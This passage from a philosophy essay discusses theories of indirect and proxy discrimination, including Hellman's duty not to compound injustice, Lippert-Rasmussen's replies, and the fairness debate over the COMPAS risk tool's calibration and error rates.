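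This explains why the law might forbid a pointless height rule even if the employer is blameless and no past injustice made women shorter. It also makes the case for the law depend on results. Suppose a bank relaxes its lending criteria so that more black applicants get mortgages, and many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes. The change may have worsened the pattern, in which case Eidelson's argument supports the old criteria. Cossette-Lefebvre (2025) also appeals to structural disadvantage, together with negligence.

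Eidelson's account fits Lippert-Rasmussen's view that a ban on indirect discrimination can be a means to a social goal. But it does not explain what complaint an applicant who fails a pointless test has against the employer. On this account, she has a legal claim because hiring her would improve the pattern. Eidelson accepts that other people may be just as badly off, or suffer as serious a wrong, and get no help from the law.

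### The duty not to compound injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, tries to identify a complaint that belongs to the victim herself. She argues that people have a moral reason not to compound injustice. Someone compounds an injustice if they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to treat the victim worse, and so deepen or prolong the harm.

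In Hellman's main example, Amy has suffered domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that sets its prices accurately will charge her more. The insurer did not abuse her, but it uses the abuse as a reason to raise her price, so she now suffers financially as well. In a second case, Aliyah went to a bad school because the state distributed money unjustly, and an employer turns her down for lack of skills. The employer cares only about skills, not about how she came to lack them. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility for extending the injustice, because it chose its hiring criteria knowing that some applicants had been denied a decent education.

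Making things worse for a victim of injustice does not by itself compound the injustice. Eidelson recounts her example of someone who opens a business near a competitor struggling after a robbery. The newcomer adds to the harm, but compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the resulting difficulties are part of the reason for opening.

Other considerations can outweigh the duty. A person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner became abusive because he was abused himself. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending the duty may change the decision only for applicants who fall slightly short. She thinks insurers should not charge Amy more, but a single insurer that spread the cost over all its customers would lose some of them to its rivals. Legislation may therefore be necessary. By 2015, forty-two US states had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims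 of domestic violence.

Hellman's account fits *Griggs* well, because Duke Power held the results of segregated schooling against black applicants. It also fits the fact that the law allows rules an employer can justify. But it does not cover the factory example, since no injustice made women shorter than men. Hellman acknowledges that some indirect discrimination compounds no injustice.

### How COMPAS can carry injustice forward

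Many US states and localities use a tool called COMPAS in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, it bases its predictions on answers to questions and does not use race. The questions cover topics such as criminal record, housing and employment, including how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage.

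Suppose employers have repeatedly turned a man away because he is black. He is often out of work and cannot afford a settled home. If the police arrest him, his answers may raise his risk score, and a judge who relies on it may keep him in jail, where he cannot look for work. The judge never considers his race, yet the man is worse off partly because of how employers treated him. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Hellman's argument could count against using unemployment or criminal history in such tools, because racial injustice has probably made both more common among people of colour.

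Better data would solve only part of this problem. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, arrest records exaggerate how much more crime black people commit, and more accurate records would help. But the man in the example really is unemployed, and that may make him more likely to reoffend. Hellman stresses that a perfectly accurate prediction can still compound injustice.

It is also hard to find inputs that past injustice has not affected. In another of her examples, a lender stops using income, because racial discrimination has lowered black applicants' pay, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Darnell, an applicant who has suffered such discrimination, may do badly on all three, because his low pay may have damaged his credit and marriage prospects, and the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health. A lender who wants to avoid compounding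 injustice has to search deliberately for better predictors, and may not find any.

### Lippert-Rasmussen's reply

In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that something is often wrong in such cases but denies that the duty not to compound injustice explains it. He distinguishes several versions of the duty and argues that decisions based on algorithms rarely conflict with some of them. Hellman's examples suggest how this could happen. If compounding meant using the injustice itself as one's reason, Amy's insurer would violate the duty but a judge using COMPAS would not, because the score treats unemployment the same whatever caused it. The duty applies to the judge only if it also covers the effects of injustice, as Hellman thinks it does.

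Lippert-Rasmussen suspects that the duty not to compound injustice gets some of its appeal from what he calls the proportionality duty. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen describe this as a duty not to disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. The most important of his three objections is that one can compound an injustice without disrespecting anyone, and that the proportionality duty then fully explains any wrong. So if a court wrongs black defendants by using the COMPAS risk-assessment tool, it does so by disrespecting them or by adding disproportionately to their unjust disadvantage.

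In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen defends a similar alternative, a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. He allows that a duty not to implicate oneself in injustice may also play a part.

These duties usually require the same conduct, so one needs a case where they differ to see which explains the wrong. Suppose two women are equally badly off because of injustice, and both lack the skills for a job. One lacks them because the state neglected her school. The other went to a good school and did not learn much, but has since lost everything to a fraud. On Hellman's view, an employer who rejects them compounds an injustice only in the first case, whereas on Lippert-Rasmussen's view the employer has the same reason to hesitate in both. His answer seems right if one asks how much each woman needs the job, but Hellman's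 seems right if one thinks the first woman can complain that the employer is holding the state's neglect against her.

Eidelson gives two examples that support Lippert-Rasmussen. In the first, an employer rejects a wealthy black woman who has recently arrived from Africa, relying on a generalisation about black applicants that is true only because of racial injustice in America. The employer compounds no injustice against her, since she has suffered little, but the decision seems objectionable in much the same way as the insurer's. Eidelson thinks this is because the employer appears to accept the injustice as normal, which is a form of disrespect. In the second, a state gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release, and one man fails because childhood abuse made him more violent. The state cares only about whether he is dangerous. Eidelson sees no wrong in its decision,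 except that it may fail to give him what the state would owe anyone equally badly off and equally dangerous.

### What Hellman can answer

Eidelson reports that Hellman stands by her view that compounding injustice is wrong whatever it expresses, and suggests that their intuitions may simply differ. Hellman could also point out that the robbed competitor is a difficult case for Lippert-Rasmussen's alternative. If the robbery has left its victim unjustly worse off than other people, a duty not to add to the harm gives the newcomer a reason not to open nearby, whatever the newcomer's motive. Many people would find it much worse to open *because* the robbery had weakened the competitor. Hellman's account explains the difference. Lippert-Rasmussen could explain it only by appealing to disrespect or to the duty not to implicate oneself in injustice, and that duty is close to what Hellman proposes.

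Hellman can also point out that a proportionate burden may still be regrettable. A hospital should not hire an unqualified surgeon, even if injustice is why the surgeon is unqualified. Hellman holds that the reason against compounding injustice still matters morally when stronger reasons defeat it. This does not settle the dispute, because Lippert-Rasmussen can say that the harm to the surgeon also remains a reason against rejecting her, even when the hospital's need outweighs it.

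Hellman's answer about misfortune gives her account less support. She imagines a prisoner, Brett, whose father and brother are in prison, and asks whether a parole board should count this against him because it predicts reoffending. If it should not, people may have a reason to avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice. Hellman is open to this, though she is more confident about injustice. But if bad luck in one's family counts in the same way as mistreatment by an employer, what matters may be that the person is already undeservedly badly off, as a harm-based account holds.

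The practical disagreement is small. In a 2020 abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, Lippert-Rasmussen says that the two duties largely cover the same cases. One example is employers who prefer men because women take more parental leave, when unjust pressure to look after children is why women take more. Both philosophers can condemn this, and both can object to COMPAS if its benefits do not justify the burden on black defendants.

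### The verdict of 2025

In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations can each explain why some typical cases of direct discrimination are wrong. Each is less successful at explaining cases of indirect discrimination, implicit bias and discrimination by algorithms. He calls the prospects of an account based on a single factor "bleak".

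The verdict is unsurprising for disrespect, since a careful employer may unknowingly use a bad test. It is more surprising for harm, because indirect discrimination involves a disadvantage by definition. But a group can be at a disadvantage compared with others without having lost anything because of the rule, like the Spanish speakers in the 2014 recruitment example. Someone who thinks the Spanish speakers still have a complaint cannot explain it by pointing to lost jobs.

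The book departs less from his earlier view than it may seem to. Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out in 2020 that his 2013 book had already conceded that harm might not explain everything and that fairness might play a role. He also argued that his harm-based account combined welfare, priority for the worse off, and desert, so it was not really a single-factor account. His reply to Hellman likewise used two factors, disrespect and disproportionate burdens. His emphasis has changed, however. In 2013 he defended harm as the main explanation and left room for others, while in 2025 he treats it as one of three accounts that all have trouble with neutral rules.

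## Algorithms that use proxies for protected traits

A bank that wants to avoid racial discrimination might delete race from the records it uses to predict who will repay a loan. This may achieve very little if the bank uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. The program can rely on other variables that correlate with race, which are called proxies.

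Suppose that a lender trains a model on past loans with race left out of the data, and that black borrowers in those records repaid less often, perhaps because discrimination had lowered their incomes. Training fits the model's predictions to the recorded outcomes, so any remaining variable that correlates with race gains weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ZIP codes. Because American housing is segregated, a model that relies on ZIP codes may turn down many of the same people as a model that used race.

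A ZIP code alone is a proxy for race with many exceptions, but a model can combine it with hundreds of other variables, each of which can correct some of the others' errors. The model can thus reconstruct race without anyone intending it, though only as far as race helps to predict repayment.

Proxies differ in strength. In an invented example, a hundred women and a hundred men apply for a job, and the employer rejects everyone below a certain height. If the rule excludes 80 women and 20 men, height is a rough proxy for sex, and someone who guessed the applicants' sex from the rejections would get 40 of the 200 wrong. If the rule excludes every woman and no man, height is a perfect proxy. Men's and women's heights overlap too much for this to be likely, but a combination of many variables might come close.

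### Neither direct nor indirect

If the employer chose the height rule to keep women out, both versions are direct discrimination on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. The second version is harder to classify if the employer cares only about height. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen discuss such cases in a 2025 article, summarised in Aarhus University's *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, and argue that some clear cases of discrimination, including prominent ones involving algorithms, are neither direct nor indirect.

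The employer does not seem to discriminate directly, because the applicants' sex is not among the reasons for rejecting them. That is even clearer for an algorithm whose data contain no variable for sex. But the rule does not look like ordinary indirect discrimination either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument, a perfect proxy matches group membership so closely that the rule works as if the employer had written "no women". An ordinary height rule accepts tall women and rejects short men, while a rule based on a perfect proxy excludes all women and no men.

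Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen call the third category non-direct discrimination. A decision of this kind is not explicitly based on group membership, but it tracks membership so closely that it might as well be.

This conflicts with Lippert-Rasmussen's earlier definitions. The second height rule disadvantages women, though it does not mention them and nobody intends it to harm them. If the disadvantage is also disproportionate, the rule meets all three conditions of his 2014 definition and is an extreme case of indirect discrimination. His 2022 definition gives the same result.

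There is a good reason to change the 2014 definition, though. Under it, the church that openly turns women away to prevent a civil war discriminates against them, but would not if it used an equally effective neutral rule instead. This difference is hard to accept if the neutral rule works exactly like the open refusal, and anyone who finds it arbitrary has a reason to treat perfect proxies differently from other neutral rules.

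The third category also covers some implicit bias. A recruiter may sincerely believe in equality and still mark women's applications down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lippert-Rasmussen describes such bias in his 2025 book as a kind of reflex that never enters the person's conscious reasoning. The applicant's sex is therefore not one of the recruiter's reasons, whereas in direct discrimination it would be. But the recruiter still reacts to women as women, unlike someone who applies a neutral rule.

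Eidelson would call this direct discrimination, because he thinks people can be motivated by reasons they are unaware of. His view is simpler, but it makes conscious and unconscious discrimination the same kind of act, although people usually seem more to blame when they discriminate consciously. Also, the recruiter's mind registers that the applicant is a woman, while the height rule makes no reference to sex. The third category may therefore contain two things that have little in common except that they fit neither of the old categories.

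### Near-perfect proxies

Suppose the height rule excludes 99 women and one man. If non-direct discrimination requires a perfect proxy, one tall woman is enough to turn the case into indirect discrimination, though hardly anything of moral importance has changed. The category would also cover very few real algorithms. If it does not require a perfect proxy, it needs a threshold for how closely the proxy must match the trait. The rule that excludes 80 women and 20 men is ordinary indirect discrimination, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between that case and the one with 99 women and one man.

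The example of the biased recruiter helps a little with this problem. He probably still hires some women, because a strong application can overcome his bias. So whatever triggers the worse treatment has to match the group, but the list of people rejected need not. An algorithm could likewise lower every woman's score and still recommend a few women. But the trigger may itself miss one woman in a hundred, and then the problem returns.

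A proxy can also pick out almost only members of one group while missing many of that group's members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges. Nearly everyone it marks down for this is a woman, but most women went to other colleges. In a 1979 case about a preference for veterans, the US Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, although almost all veterans were men. One reason was that many non-veterans were also men.

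Some scholars would ask why a variable is useful rather than how closely it matches the protected trait. On their view, a variable is a proxy for sex if it predicts success in the job only because it correlates with sex. Attendance at a women's college could then be a proxy even though it identifies few women. Height might not be one, however closely it matched sex, if the job required tall people.

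A law review article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, considers capping how much power a variable may have as a proxy. Treating proxy power as a matter of degree seems sensible. Non-direct discrimination would then be one end of a scale, with no sharp boundary between it and indirect discrimination. Many useful legal categories have vague boundaries, but the lack of a sharp one here would weaken the claim to have found a third *kind* of discrimination.

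### Whether a perfect proxy is as wrong as using race

In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) set the classification aside and ask how bad the practice is in tools that predict reoffending and so affect criminal sentences. They compare a tool that contains a perfect proxy for race with one that uses race openly, which they call explicit profiling, and with older tools that contain only imperfect proxies.

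Their answer depends on what makes discrimination wrong. If it is wrong because it treats people worse for things they cannot control, all three kinds of tool are usually at fault, since even the older ones use factors such as age. If it is wrong because of its results, explicit profiling and a perfect proxy are equally bad in most respects, because both give each offender the same classification. But someone who does not know that a tool tracks race is less likely to feel humiliated by it.

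The older tools may treat a group better or worse than a perfect proxy would. Davies and Douglas imagine a racial group whose members are often poor, which makes them more likely to reoffend, but also have strong family ties, which make them less likely to. An older tool that measured only poverty would overestimate their risk. A model that measured both would be a more accurate proxy for race and would treat them better.

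Davies and Douglas think that if discrimination is wrong because it expresses disrespect, using a perfect proxy can be just as wrong as explicit profiling. They describe two isolated towns, Springfield, which is entirely white, and Shelbyville, which is entirely black. The people of Springfield hate everyone from Shelbyville without knowing the towns' racial makeup. They then learn it, and also learn that racism drove Shelbyville's founders out of Springfield, but their hatred continues. Davies and Douglas argue that "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" now expresses racial contempt, even when said by someone who has not heard the news. This would be much less clear if Shelbyville were only 55 per cent black and Springfield 55 per cent white. Similarly, once people know that a tool contains a perfect proxy for an oppressed race, continuing to use it without trying to limit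 the damage may be as disrespectful as using race itself.

The example is persuasive, but it doesn't cover everything Davies and Douglas call a perfect proxy. They count a proxy as perfect if adding race to the model would change none of its predictions. A model could meet that condition without identifying who is black, for instance if poverty explained the whole racial difference in reoffending. Rating poor people of every race as dangerous may well be unjust, but unlike avoiding Shelbyville, it doesn't obviously express contempt for black people.

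Davies and Douglas conclude that hiding race from a machine-learning tool may not make its use any less wrong. They also argue that correcting a tool by taking race into account, such as by setting a different risk threshold for each group, should not be ruled out just because it involves direct discrimination, since the uncorrected tool may be as bad.

On the harm-based account that Lippert-Rasmussen defended in 2013, it should matter little whether a tool uses race or a perfect proxy for it, provided the same people go to prison for the same time. But harm cannot explain why a perfect proxy might seem worse than a rough one that does equal harm. Disrespect in the sense of a bad attitude does not explain it either, because the people who build and use the tool may not know that it uses a proxy. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen likewise concludes that the usual accounts are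 less successful with algorithms.

### Other ways to classify algorithms

Whether discrimination is classified as direct or indirect matters legally because an employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is justified, but there is generally no such defence for direct discrimination. EU law defines direct sex discrimination as treating someone less favourably "on grounds of sex" than another person in a comparable situation (Kelly-Lyth 2025, *Algorithmic discrimination*).

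Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, argue that some algorithms discriminate directly in this legal sense, even if nobody meant them to, because they use proxies inherently linked to a protected trait. Pregnancy is the standard example outside computing. The EU's highest court has held since 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, though most female applicants are not pregnant.

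Weerts and colleagues propose testing whether a variable, or a combination of variables, can stand in for the protected trait, and whether the algorithm uses it that way to make decisions. The second height rule would probably meet both tests, and the employer could not then defend it by citing business needs.

If they are right, EU courts can deal with the clearest cases without a third category. Capellà Ricart (2024), in *Discriminación algorítmica*, instead finds European law's division into direct and indirect discrimination inadequate for algorithms. But a legislature that added non-direct discrimination would still have to decide whether employers could justify it. Its resemblance to an explicit ban suggests that they should not be able to, though the absence of any bad intention suggests the opposite.

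Thomsen questions the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen report his view that some of their defining features do not apply to algorithms, which mainly discriminate *between* groups and not *against* them. A risk score sorts people but makes nobody worse off until a judge acts on it. The same is true of Duke Power's aptitude test, which harmed nobody until the company used the results. This is a reason to judge how a score is used as well as the score itself, whether or not a computer produced it.

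### Unequal error rates

Much of the public argument about algorithms has concerned their mistakes rather than their inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk tool used by American courts, made different mistakes about black and white offenders. According to Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, COMPAS wrongly classified 44.9 per cent of the black offenders who did not reoffend as dangerous, compared with 23.5 per cent of the white offenders who did not. It wrongly classified 28.0 per cent of the black offenders who did reoffend as not dangerous, compared with 47.7 per cent of the white offenders who did. Its overall accuracy was the same for both groups.

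The first pair of figures are false positive rates. A false positive rate is the number of people wrongly predicted to reoffend divided by the number who do not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, accepted the figures but replied that the tool was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that among people with the same score, the same proportion of black and white people go on to reoffend.

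Another invented case shows why a tool can rarely satisfy both standards. Groups A and B each contain 100 offenders, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B will reoffend. In both groups the tool flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend and 20 per cent of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| Rightly flagged | 48 | 24 |
| Will not reoffend | 40 | 70 |
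| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 14 |
| All flagged | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those flagged who reoffend | 86% | 63% |

The error rates are equal, but a flagged person is more likely to reoffend in group A than in group B. For a flag to be equally reliable in both groups, the tool could wrongly flag only 4 people in group B while still catching 24 reoffenders there. The false positive rate would then be about 6 per cent in group B and 20 per cent in group A. ProPublica found this pattern, with black offenders in the position of group A. Unless the tool is perfectly accurate or the groups reoffend at the same rate, it cannot be calibrated and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups.

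Lippert-Rasmussen notes that biased policing may account for part of the recorded difference in reoffending. Some unequal error rates do not come from such differences. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen cite a study of commercial software that classifies people's gender from photographs. IBM's program misclassified 34.7 per cent of dark-skinned women and 0.3 per cent of light-skinned men, a gap that cannot be defended by appealing to calibration.

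### Hiring and sentencing

Several philosophers agree with Northpointe that a fair algorithm must be calibrated. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) tests this view against ordinary hiring. Researchers often look for bias in hiring with audit studies, sending employers matching applications under male and female names. If the names make no difference to employers' responses, the researchers conclude that this stage of hiring is free of unfair gender bias.

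Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee correctly judges 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 90 per cent of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are. So 84 per cent of the approved men are qualified, compared with 27 per cent of the approved women. The committee is badly calibrated, yet an audit study would find no discrimination, and few people would say it is unfair to men.

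Three claims now seem plausible, but any two of them rule out the remaining one:

1. Lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. Lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

To defend the first claim, Lippert-Rasmussen supposes that the committee gives every man five extra points. This might reduce the miscalibration without removing it. Anyone who thinks calibration is necessary for fairness would then have to say that the men still suffer from bias, even though the committee favours them over equally qualified women.

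For the second claim, he relies mainly on the burden of proof and rejects several suggested differences. One is that COMPAS is an algorithm and the committee is not. But if a computer and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange if only the computer's verdicts were unfair. Another is that punishment harms people while a job benefits them. He replies that our view of fairness would not change if the job turned out to be a bad one. A third is that the state bears some responsibility for the conditions that lead black offenders to reoffend, while a private employer may not be to blame for women's lack of experience. He replies that people who care about calibration would still care about it if the offenders were recent immigrants and the injustice had happened abroad.

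On the third claim, Lippert-Rasmussen adapts an argument that the philosopher Robert Long uses to defend calibration. Long says that a higher false positive rate for black people does not by itself give a black defendant a complaint of procedural unfairness, because COMPAS would have given him the same score had he been white and otherwise the same. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that an unqualified man whom the committee rejects is in the same position. Had he been a woman, he would have had the same 10 per cent chance of being wrongly approved, so he has no complaint about the lack of calibration either.

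Lippert-Rasmussen therefore suggests a weaker version of the third claim, that miscalibration in sentencing is unfair *unless* it results from different rates of reoffending. This is consistent with the other two claims, and it allows miscalibration to be a sign of bias in other cases. He is confident that the same standards should apply to algorithms and to ordinary decisions, but less sure which of the three claims to give up. He also allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness. He does not recommend that judges adjust risk scores by race, since preventing crime and the legitimacy of the courts also matter.

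His argument is effective against the view that fairness always requires calibration, but it supports ProPublica's case less than it may seem to. The committee seems fair largely because changing only an applicant's sex would not change the outcome. COMPAS passes the same test, since race is not one of its inputs. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that a black defendant would probably have had better schooling and a better job if he had been white all his life, but he thinks this matters for social justice more broadly, not for whether the procedure is fair. However, a perfect proxy also passes the test. An employer with the second height rule would treat a man and a woman of the same height alike and still hire no women.
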